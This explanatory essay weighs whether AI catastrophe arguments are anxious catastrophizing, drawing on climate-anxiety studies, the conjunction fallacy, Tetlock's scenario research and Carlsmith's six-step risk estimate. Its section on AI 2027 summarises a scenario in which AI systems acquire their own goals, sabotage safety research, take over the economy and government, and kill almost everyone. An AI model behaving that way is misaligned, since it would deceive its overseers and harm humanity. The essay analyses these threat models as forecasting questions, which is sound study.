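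The two sides disagree about how much anxiety is fitting. Fritz borrows a distinction between emotions of the wrong "shape", such as anxiety about a harmless insect, and emotions of the wrong "size", which are too strong or too weak. Someone who learns of a significant chance of a massive ecological disaster, and feels only the twinge they would feel at the thought of a child stubbing a toe, is not anxious enough. But we can't judge whether someone's anxiety about AI is the right size without estimating how probable and how severe the catastrophe is, and the two sides dispute that estimate.

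Fritz also separates fitting anxiety from prudent anxiety, the kind that does a person good. Suppose someone you love has just had an operation that is equally likely to have gone well or badly, and you can't find out which for another five minutes. Anxiety fits the situation, but it can't help either of you. So a therapist may have good reason to reduce a client's anxiety about AI without thinking the client is wrong about the danger, especially if the client can do nothing about it.

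### What climate anxiety research can and cannot separate

Climate anxiety is the closest parallel that psychologists have studied. People who worry about climate change also fear a global danger, and their opponents have also accused them of being unbalanced. Verplanken and Roy (2013), in *My Worries Are Rational, Climate Change Is Not*, tested that accusation, citing phrases such as "global warming hysteria". They surveyed 132 people, most of them students, about how habitually they worried about the environment, and gave them a standard questionnaire for pathological worry. The correlation between the two was −0.05, close to zero. But people who worried more habitually about the environment also did more to protect it, such as recycling and taking shorter showers (a correlation of 0.37).

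Later research finds more overlap between anxiety about the environment and anxiety in general. *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the relationship of eco‐emotions* (2026) combined 33 studies of 14,692 young adults and found a correlation of 0.34 between the two. If scores on both were roughly bell-shaped, about 61% of people with above-average environmental anxiety would also have above-average general anxiety, compared with 39% of everyone else. In *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community* (2025), the correlation was 0.47 among Chilean scholars who work on climate change. *The psychosocial impact of climate change* (2026) pooled similar research and found that results varied widely between studies, so an average such as 0.34 is only a rough guide.

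Some of the disagreement probably comes from what the questionnaires ask. Verplanken and Roy asked how habitual people's worries were. Many later researchers used the Climate Anxiety Scale, which was designed to detect clinically significant anxiety, according to *Toward a unified understanding of climate anxiety* (Hempel, Geiger and Betsch, 2025). In *Eco-anxiety* (2022), Kurth and Pihkala object that the scale includes items on crying and guilt, which are not anxiety. Emotional problems of many kinds will raise scores on such a scale, which may exaggerate the link between concern about the climate and general anxiety. But Hempel and colleagues note that few people in the general population have severe symptoms, which can make correlations look weaker than they are. In their survey of 1,003 German adults, climate anxiety was related to neuroticism, a general tendency towards negative emotions,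 but distinct from it. It was also distinct from how risky people thought climate change was for their health.

These researchers separate ordinary from pathological worry mainly by asking whether it disrupts a person's sleep, work or social life, not by comparing the person's fear with the size of the danger. Kurth and Pihkala report that, by this standard, only a small share of people have climate anxiety at or near clinical levels. The distinction is still rough. *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults* (Rodney-Wolf, Eisenschmidt and Schmitz, 2026) reviews 51 studies whose estimates of how many young people were affected range from 18% to 90%. It calls for research that distinguishes adaptive from maladaptive responses.

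In *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* (2024), one participant said that a "doomsday panic" had given way to "a sober concern", though they still knew what the risks were. This is one person's account, but it shows that treatment can relieve distress without changing someone's mind about the danger.

Psychologists can describe climate worry as a reasonable response because climate scientists have established the danger independently, but the danger from AI has not been established in the same way. Verplanken and Roy call habitual environmental worry "constructive" partly because worriers took shorter showers, but shorter showers are constructive only if they help solve a real problem. People who habitually worried about an imaginary danger and prepared for it diligently could get the same scores. A similar study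 of people worried about AI could show that they were mentally healthy, but not that they were right.

### How much a sign should change your mind

The Chilean scholars have good grounds for concern about the climate, and those who are more anxious in general also tend to be more anxious about it. So anxiety can also accompany well-founded concern. Before using any sign against an argument, a critic needs to know how often it accompanies sound arguments as well as unsound ones.

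In an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 arguments are unsound and 100 are sound, so an argument picked at random has a 50% chance of being unsound. An anxious tone appears in 80 of the unsound arguments and 60 of the sound ones. Of the 140 arguments with an anxious tone, 80 are unsound, or 57%, so noticing the tone raises the probability only slightly. Now suppose 60 of the unsound arguments and 10 of the sound ones misquote their main source. Of the 70 arguments with a misquotation, 60 are unsound, or 86%.

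| Invented sign | Unsound arguments with it | Sound arguments with it | Chance an argument is unsound if it has the sign | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious tone | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 57% | 33% |
| Misquoted source | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 86% | 31% |

The general rule uses odds, which are the chance that an argument is unsound divided by the chance that it is sound:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of unsound arguments with the sign / share of sound arguments with the sign)

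The last term is 80/60, or about 1.3, for the anxious tone and 60/10, or 6, for the misquotation. A diagnostic feature is much more common in unsound arguments than in sound ones, so finding it should change one's view. Only the misquotation is diagnostic, even though the anxious tone appears in more of the unsound arguments. A critic who had collected only unsound arguments about AI would find an anxious tone in four out of five of them and could easily mistake it for the better sign.

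Weak signs can add up, but only if they are reasonably independent. Three such signs, each as weak as the anxious tone, would together raise the chance that an argument is unsound from 50% to about 70%. However, an anxious tone, poor sleep and compulsive reading of AI news may all come from the same anxiety. If so, counting them as three separate pieces of evidence would overstate the chance that the argument is unsound.

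Even a strong sign bears only on the argument, since the conclusion of an unsound one may still be true.

Researchers could replace the invented numbers with real ones by asking judges to rate AI risk arguments without knowing who wrote them, and then measuring how anxious the writers were. This would be difficult because the judges would have to agree on which arguments were sound, and people who know the subject well disagree about that.

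### Anxiety among people worried about AI

The recent evidence on anxiety about AI is mostly headline figures and therapists' impressions. One in four Americans feels anxious about AI, according to a survey by the therapy company Thriveworks in KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026). But a person can be anxious about losing their job to AI without having thought about extinction, so this figure doesn't measure how many people fear a catastrophe.

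Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, reports that therapists are seeing more clients who are anxious about AI. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times that such fears now come up regularly in her work, including among clients outside the technology industry. She said that in her career she had "never seen an existential threat like this". These reports indicate what people bring to therapy, but people who seek therapy are not typical of everyone who worries about AI.

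Some people who work on AI apparently have trouble finding a therapist who understands their situation. In *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the clinician Ramaiz (2026) says that these clients often spend their first few sessions explaining their work, and offers therapists free training. A therapist who has never come across the arguments about AI risk may mistake a widely discussed concern for a private fear, but can still ask whether the client is sleeping.

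None of these three accounts compares how anxious people are in general with how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. A study could do so by following Hempel and colleagues, who measured neuroticism, climate anxiety and perceived risk in the same people. Their participants rated how likely and how dangerous various climate-related health risks were, and the researchers averaged the two ratings because they were so closely related. A study of AI would need to analyse the two ratings separately, because the charge of catastrophizing is mainly about probability.

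Studies should also include sceptics and compare people with similar knowledge of AI. If the anxious participants gave much higher probabilities of catastrophe than the calm ones, temperament would probably be part of the explanation. But the result would not show whether the anxious participants' estimates were too high or the calm participants' too low.

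## Do detailed scenarios make catastrophe seem too likely?

Even calm professional forecasters can overestimate the likelihood of a disaster when someone describes in detail how it might happen. Such descriptions, called scenarios, have become a popular way of arguing about AI risk. In one version of the best-known example, *AI 2027*, nearly everyone dies. This story is far less vague than typical worry, but research on forecasting gives critics a different reason to distrust it.

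### The conjunction fallacy

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They reported the answers in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the probability of "a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the USA and the Soviet Union" in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of "a Russian invasion of Poland" together with the same suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which stop a few large answers from dominating.)

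The longer description can't be the likelier one, because any year with both an invasion and a suspension is also a year with a suspension. In symbols:

P(invasion and suspension) = P(suspension) × P(invasion | suspension) ≤ P(suspension)

The conjunction fallacy is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. The forecasters did the same with a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which they put at 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when it came with a dramatic rise in oil prices. In both cases the added event supplies a cause. It is easier to see why the superpowers might break off relations after an invasion than for no stated reason.

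Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, but the study doesn't show which was wrong. Mentioning the invasion may have made the crisis too easy to believe. Or the forecasters who got the bare question may have set their estimate too low because they didn't think of Poland, which was under martial law at the time. In that case, the story helped the other group by bringing up a possibility they might have missed.

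The wording of the question also affects how many people commit the fallacy. In the same paper, 65% of respondents committed it when asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. When asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did. A reader of an AI scenario could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures the whole story happens, and in how many the outcome happens by any route.

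Under the conjunction rule, a catastrophe is at least as likely as any single story that ends in one. If a particular story about AI has one chance in 10,000 of coming true, the probability of catastrophe is at least one in 10,000, and it could still be 1% or 50%. Critics sometimes apply the rule backwards. They correctly point out that a published story is very improbable because it contains so many specific events, but then treat this as a reason to think catastrophe is improbable. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument is different, because an argument may need all its steps. Readers commit the conjunction fallacy when they find a story convincing and take that feeling as an estimate of how likely the outcome is.

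### The unpacking effect

A scenario describes one route to disaster. A list of many routes can mislead in another way, which Tversky and Derek Koehler explained in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of one possibility, A, against its alternative, B, by comparing how much support each has in their minds:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A), the support for A, is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads a description of A. Support depends on how the event is described. "Death from a natural cause" covers the same deaths as "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause", but the second phrase brings more evidence to mind. As a result, people judge an event more probable when it is split into specific ways it could happen, which is called the unpacking effect.

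Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely different causes were for a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a whole put the likelihood at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate for the whole category was 32%, while the separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

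Natural causes in fact accounted for more than 90% of American deaths. Unpacking them brought the students' estimates closer to the truth, and unpacking unnatural causes took them further from it. So when someone has unpacked a possibility, we know which way their estimate probably moved, but not whether it became more accurate. Listing ways AI could cause a catastrophe will improve the estimates of people who underrate the risk because they have never thought about how it could happen, but it will worsen the estimates of people who already overrate it.

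Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky refined the theory in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997). They found that naming the parts within a single question can raise an estimate, and that asking for a separate probability for each part can raise the total further:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

A reader who gives a probability to each of ten ways AI could kill everyone is therefore more likely to overestimate the risk than one who reads the list and gives a single probability at the end. But Steven Sloman and colleagues found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking* (2004) that people can give a category a lower probability when the examples are unusual, so a list of far-fetched AI disasters might make readers less worried.

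### Tetlock's scenario exercises

These experiments used short questions, mostly with students. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried something closer to real scenario work with experts. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes that work and draws on almost twenty years of the experts' predictions. The more accurate experts were those he called foxes, who know many small things, distrust grand theories and readily see the case for other outcomes. Hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, were less accurate. But the foxes lost their advantage when they worked with scenarios, as Collins explains in a review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

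Some consultants sell scenario writing to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, on the theory that people who imagine more futures will be less sure of the one they expect. Tetlock tested the technique on two topics, the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. In the Canadian exercise, held while Quebec's separatists were seeking a referendum on independence, the experts' probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to about 1, as they should. The experts then gave a probability to each branch of a tree of more specific possibilities, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony. These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and 2.09 among the foxes.

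The blog post *Mind Wide Open* describes the same pattern for both topics. After imagining the scenarios, experts judged every outcome more likely than before, including outcomes that never happened. Foxes who specialized in the topic made the largest errors, presumably because they could imagine each scenario in convincing detail. Tetlock's own explanation is that, as the images become vivid, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed possibilities that didn't fit their theory.

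Scenario exercises commonly end with people adjusting their probabilities until they add up to 1. According to Collins, this correction did not return the foxes to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

The correction can fail. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance that things go well. She splits the disaster into four versions and gives them 10%, 8%, 7% and 5%, which add up to 30%. She doesn't split the good outcome and leaves it at 90%, so her total is 120%. Dividing everything by 1.2 brings the total back to 100%, but the disaster has gone from 10% to 25% without any new evidence.

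| What she does with the good outcome | Disaster, total before rescaling | Good outcome, total before rescaling | Disaster after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it whole | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| Splits it, and its total grows by half | 30% | 135% | 18% |
| Splits it, and its total triples | 30% | 270% | 10% |

The general rule uses odds:

odds of disaster after rescaling = odds before × (growth of the disaster total / growth of the good total)

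Rescaling returns her to 10% only if both totals grew by the same factor. If she had split only the good outcome, rescaling would have left her too optimistic.

Tetlock's results are strong evidence that scenario work makes people's probabilities inconsistent, because probabilities that add up to 2.09 are wrong whatever happens in Canada. They are weaker evidence that it makes people less accurate, because they cover only two topics and the outcome of one was very close. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by 50.6% to 49.4%. An expert who had moved from 20% to 45% would have scored worse, but it isn't obvious that 45% was the worse estimate. Still, Tetlock had reason to distrust the defence that a failed prediction nearly came true, because his experts often used it for their own predictions and almost none of them used it for anyone else's.

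### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

A later experiment on far more people found that learning to use scenarios helped forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes two years of the Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock helped to run in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In the first year, the team randomly assigned forecasters to no training or to a course of about 45 minutes on either scenarios or probability. The scenario course taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. The probability course taught them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

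The team measured accuracy with Brier scores, which run from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training, and those with probability training were the most accurate. Among people who worked alone, the average scores in the first week of a question were 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Midway through the time a question was open, scenario training gave them no visible advantage. They averaged 0.40 with or without it, and 0.36 with probability training.

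The course probably succeeded where Tetlock's exercise failed because it included warnings against overpredicting change, writing incoherent scenarios, and letting the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 1. Mellers and colleagues tested the course as a whole, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from imagining futures and how much from the warnings.

For the second year the team dropped scenario training and kept probability training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of the project and reports that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. Someone writing AI scenarios could take this as a reason to learn about probability first. But the questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average and concerned events such as Silvio Berlusconi's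 departure from office. The forecasters usually knew the possible outcomes, whereas people assessing a new technology may not know what could go wrong.

### The case for imagining disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has thought of. An analyst who considers only what has happened gives everything else a probability of zero. The paper proposes that one group keep writing detailed catastrophe scenarios while another group, like insurance underwriters, estimates how likely and how costly each one would be.

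They support the proposal with a mathematical model. For a given kind of catastrophe, let λ be how often it happens per year, ξ the average loss when it does, and π the share of this risk that an analyst would take into account without any organized speculation. Then:

amount by which the analyst underestimates the yearly loss = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose an AI-assisted attack would happen once in 50 years and cost $100 billion, for an expected loss of $2 billion a year. An analyst who counts only a quarter of the risk will estimate the loss at $0.5 billion a year, which is $1.5 billion too low. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that analysts who refuse to speculate underestimate how often catastrophes happen.

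This conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. In its basic version, the underwriters can misestimate losses, but their errors average out to zero. Tetlock's experts, however, erred mostly in one direction. If imagining a disaster tends to make people overestimate its probability, a group that imagines hundreds could end up further from the truth than an analyst who imagines none.

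Carpenter and colleagues consider this possibility separately. If the writers produce an alarming story and the underwriters are over-anxious too, an analyst who ignores the exercise can do better. If the underwriters are calm, they can read the story sceptically and give it a probability near zero. This is the main reason to keep the two groups apart, but the model assumes that the underwriters have good judgment. The story about Poland influenced Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters even though they had not written it.

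In the proposal's main example, the US Treasury asks insurers to imagine a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11:00 on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest. The detail is useful because insurers need to know things like the wind direction to estimate their losses. Asking them for the probability of this exact attack would be pointless, because it is practically zero and would be even if a radioactive bomb somewhere in the country were quite likely. Getting an overall probability from such scenarios requires grouping them and adding up their probabilities, and the unpacking effect can make that total too high.

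### What *AI 2027* claimed

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Eli Lifland, a co-author, went through the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that automate coding early in 2027. China steals one of them, which makes the race between the two countries closer. The systems then speed up their own development, and within about a year they are far better than people at every intellectual task. By then they have goals of their own, and OpenBrain's staff see signs that they are sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

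The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues, the AIs gradually take over the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and ends up with AIs that do what people want.

*AI 2027* describes faster progress than Kokotajlo's co-authors expected, and one of them suggests reading it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo's own median estimate for the start of the rapid phase was 2027 when they began writing, but had moved to 2028 by publication. The same co-author explains in *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario was one of many possible futures, the one that seemed most likely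 to the team, and that reality would probably differ from it in many ways.

Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors tried to make the story as plausible as they could at that level of detail. They chose what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether the AIs would have the wrong goals, but on smaller ones they had to pick something. They gave the AIs' specific goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

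He also described a problem that critics of elaborate scenarios tend to overlook. A story without surprises may be less realistic overall than one with a few, even though each surprise is improbable. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always writes down the most likely outcome will leave it out every month. But the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises.

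Lifland also gave a more troubling reason for writing a scenario, which is that it reaches a wide audience because it "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That feeling may get people to consider a danger they would otherwise have ignored, but they may also mistake it for evidence, which is how the conjunction fallacy works. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, says that the work can be read either as a forecast or as speculative fiction that tries to convert its readers, and recommends both readings.

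### What the critics objected to

Gary Marcus found the story as vivid as a thriller but complained that it lacked the probabilities a serious forecast needs. The story came with separate forecasts of computing power, timing and the AIs' goals, so his complaint applies more to the story than to the whole project. It still matters, because many more people will read the story than the forecasts.

A blogger and physicist who writes as titotal did read the appendices, and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One of the models extrapolated the length of coding task that AI systems can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5, the next 4.05, and so on. The whole infinite series adds up to:

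5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

In the model, AI can do tasks of unlimited length after 50 months, however short the tasks were at the start. titotal argued that the choice of curve therefore largely determined the forecast, that little evidence supported that choice, and that the curve fitted past data badly. titotal objected to people treating the model as rigorous research, not to rough models in general.

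This objection is about the date, and a later date would not make the bad ending less likely once such systems exist. But it does show that a detailed story and a mathematical model can each make the other look more solid than it is. Readers may trust a story they would otherwise doubt because there is a model behind it, or accept a model they can't follow because the story makes sense.

titotal also found that a graph the team had shared did not match its model. The team later acknowledged an error in the graph, in its own assessment of the scenario.

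### How the early predictions turned out

That assessment, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), compares AI progress in 2025 with the story's predictions and concludes that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the story's predictions about what AI systems would be like were on schedule.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
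|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The team grouped them by subject first, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from the autumn of 2025, put progress only about a month behind the story. The AI Futures Project explained in a comment that one of the larger misses came from overestimating how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. It made that estimate before a trial found that AI tools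 slowed some experienced programmers down.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid phase set in 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

We can learn something from these grades about the authors' skill at forecasting AI products, but very little about catastrophe. A correct prediction of OpenAI's revenue is hardly evidence that AI systems will deceive their makers. Some predictions were also easy, and the team admits that one passage was already true when it was published. The parts of the story that matter most to the argument about risk come later.

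But the authors did write down claims that other people could check, which someone merely elaborating a fear has no need to do. Another example is the forum post *Situational Awareness* (2026), which grades an earlier essay of the same name that predicted human-level AI by 2027. The post rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as either open or too early to judge, and it states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

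### Using scenarios without believing them

Some scenario writers avoid the question of probability. CFG, a European think tank, calls its AI scenarios "not predictive" and offers them as a way to find plausible paths and important decisions. Readers may still come to think the outcomes are more likely, because the scenarios are just as vivid with the disclaimer.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, similarly recommends that government planners use AI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of treating them as precise estimates. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would matter a great deal and requires advance preparation. The review finds that AI forecasting is still immature. Few of its forecasts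 have known outcomes, so nobody can measure the field's calibration, and independent researchers have not properly tested its most influential models.

Planning without a probability works well for deciding what to think about but less well for deciding what to give up. A contingency plan for an AI takeover is cheap enough for a government to write even if the chance is tiny, but the government needs at least a rough idea of the odds before it halts a profitable industry. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking how the odds would change under different policies, which is more useful than a single figure but still requires people to estimate probabilities.

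So readers of a frightening scenario should find out whether its author used it to discover possibilities or to set a probability. They can ask what the author estimated before writing the story and what changed that estimate. *AI 2027* does fairly well on this test. Kokotajlo already expected the rapid phase around 2027 when the team began, and Lifland says the team first listed hypotheses about the AIs' goals and then put the most likely into the story.

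The scenario's introduction, which *Article: AI 2027* reprints, says that writing out the whole picture can make its authors realize that something "is more or less likely". Revising an estimate for this reason is legitimate if they can name what they learned. In Lifland's example, the team tried to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but could not find one that seemed realistic because the race between companies and countries left too little time. Other people can examine that obstacle and look for a way around it. If an author can only say that the disaster felt more real after writing it down, the estimate should go back to where it was.

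It also matters whether the author unpacked the benign futures in as much detail as the disastrous ones. Unlike many scenarios, *AI 2027* has a good ending as well as a bad one, but the two separate only after AI has automated research and acquired the wrong goals. It has no version in which progress stalls for ten years or the AIs' faults turn out to be easy to fix. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that with unlimited time he and his coauthors would have portrayed a wide range of futures. The RAND review has a similar gap. It mostly assumes that AI will keep improving, and says that it does not develop the stagnation alternative in detail.

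Sceptics can make the same mistake. Someone might list five separate ways for things to go well, such as regulation, chip shortages, slow adoption, better safety research and an early warning, but only one vague way for them to go badly, "the robots take over". Even if they felt calm, they would probably be too confident of survival.

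## When does a long chain of steps weaken an argument?

An argument may need every one of its steps to be true, unlike a scenario, which can get most of its details wrong and still be right about the ending. People who fear an AI catastrophe usually argue that companies will build AI more capable than humans, that it will have the wrong goals, that nobody will stop it in time, and that it will be able to overpower everyone. A sceptic who has only slight doubts about each claim can still have strong doubts about the conclusion.

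### Multiplying the steps

To find the probability that several things all happen, multiply the probability of the first by the probability of each later one, given that everything before it has happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If an argument has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each the chance is 59%, and at 50% each it is 3%. So someone can, without contradiction, think every step of an argument is likely and its conclusion is probably false.

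Adding a step to an argument weakens it only if the step is a new requirement, not a more detailed description of an existing one. Suppose you think a friend has an 80% chance of arriving on time, and I ask you separately about her train and her walk from the station. Your two answers should multiply to 80%, or about 89% each if they are equal. If you say 80% to both, you have cut your estimate to 64% without learning anything new about your friend. This is the reverse of the unpacking effect, where splitting an event into alternatives raises the estimate.

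 (Correction: in the friend example, read "someone asks you" for "I ask you".)

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) assigns a probability to each step of one version of the argument. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, to estimate how likely certain AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems make plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking and persuasion.

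| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product | Running product if the first five steps are each ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 68% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 34% |
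| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 13% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 12% |

He gives reasons for doubting the steps as well as for believing them. For instance, the incentives might be weaker than they look if companies can do most of the work with collections of specialized systems that don't plan. He puts the fifth step at only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from humanity losing control of its future. He gives less support for some of the other numbers. The 65% for the first step comes from a forecast of AI progress that he doesn't defend in the report, and he says he hasn't thought very much about the sixth step.

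The last column shows how sensitive the answer is. Two careful people could easily differ by ten points on any of these steps. Raising five of them by ten points moves the answer from 5% to 12%, and lowering the same five by ten points moves it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

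In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he changed. Someone who now regards the first step as settled would get 8% if they kept the other estimates the same, but those may need to change too. He was optimistic about the third step partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety, and researchers will have less time if the systems arrive much sooner.

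### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the AI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticized this forecast after Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's numbers, Trump's chance should then have been 25%, but bettors on prediction markets put it at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

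Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. It makes an event look improbable by multiplying the probabilities of many steps, when the steps are unnecessary or their probabilities are set too low. He describes three ways to commit it.

People may include steps that the event doesn't need. The product then covers only one route to the event, and the full probability is higher:

P(event) = P(event by this route) + P(event by any other route)

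Carlsmith's second step, for example, requires strong incentives to build dangerous systems, but he notes that someone might build them out of scientific curiosity. He therefore treats his 5% as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for routes that skip a step. Yudkowsky doesn't think overlooking such routes did much harm in Silver's case.

People may also estimate each step without updating on the earlier ones having happened. Suppose an unknown player enters a chess tournament, and you think she is equally likely to be a beginner who will lose every game or a master who will win every game. She has a 50% chance of winning her first game. If you also give her a 50% chance in each of the next three, you get about a 6% chance that she wins all four. But if she wins the first, she must be the master and will win the rest, so the correct chance is 50%.

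Real cases are harder, because a surprising success can have many explanations. The programmer Jeff Kaufman multiplied about 30 probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the reason might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make it more likely that someone would develop a way to revive people. Tracing such effects through 30 steps is very hard.

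Updating on earlier steps doesn't always make later ones more likely, though. If AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, that would be evidence that they were dangerous and that safeguards had failed, but it would also frighten governments into acting. Carlsmith considers both effects when he estimates the probability of the fifth step.

The remaining error is reluctance to give any step a high probability. After four stages, the market price implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and then an 80% chance that he would win the convention. Yudkowsky says these figures would have sounded overconfident without a market behind them. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will give an event split into twenty steps a chance of about 12% at most, even if it is nearly certain, so a sceptic who wants a low answer has a reason to keep adding steps.

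Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory doesn't by itself prove that 2% was wrong. Silver had already raised his estimate to about 5% by September 2015, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*. In a retrospective quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that both figures were too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To reach that range with his six stages, he would have needed to give each about 70% instead of 50%. An error of twenty percentage points would be hard to notice in any one stage, but across all six it made the total more than seven times too small.

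### In defence of multiplying

The product rule is correct, and all three errors lie in choosing the steps or their probabilities, so Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that people never reason this way. He had cited Kaufman's cryonics estimate as an especially bad example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

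One person's recollection isn't much evidence, but Yudkowsky offers only two cases, and the outcome of one, cryonics, is still unknown. His post gives good reasons to check a chain for three errors. It doesn't establish that multiplying steps usually produces estimates that are too low, so having several stages isn't enough reason to dismiss an estimate.

Carlsmith discusses this objection in his report and replies that people who use very few steps, or guess the conclusion directly, may overlook how many things have to go wrong. A bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and some events do require many conditions. He also recalculated the risk with three steps: the systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, close to his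 original answer.

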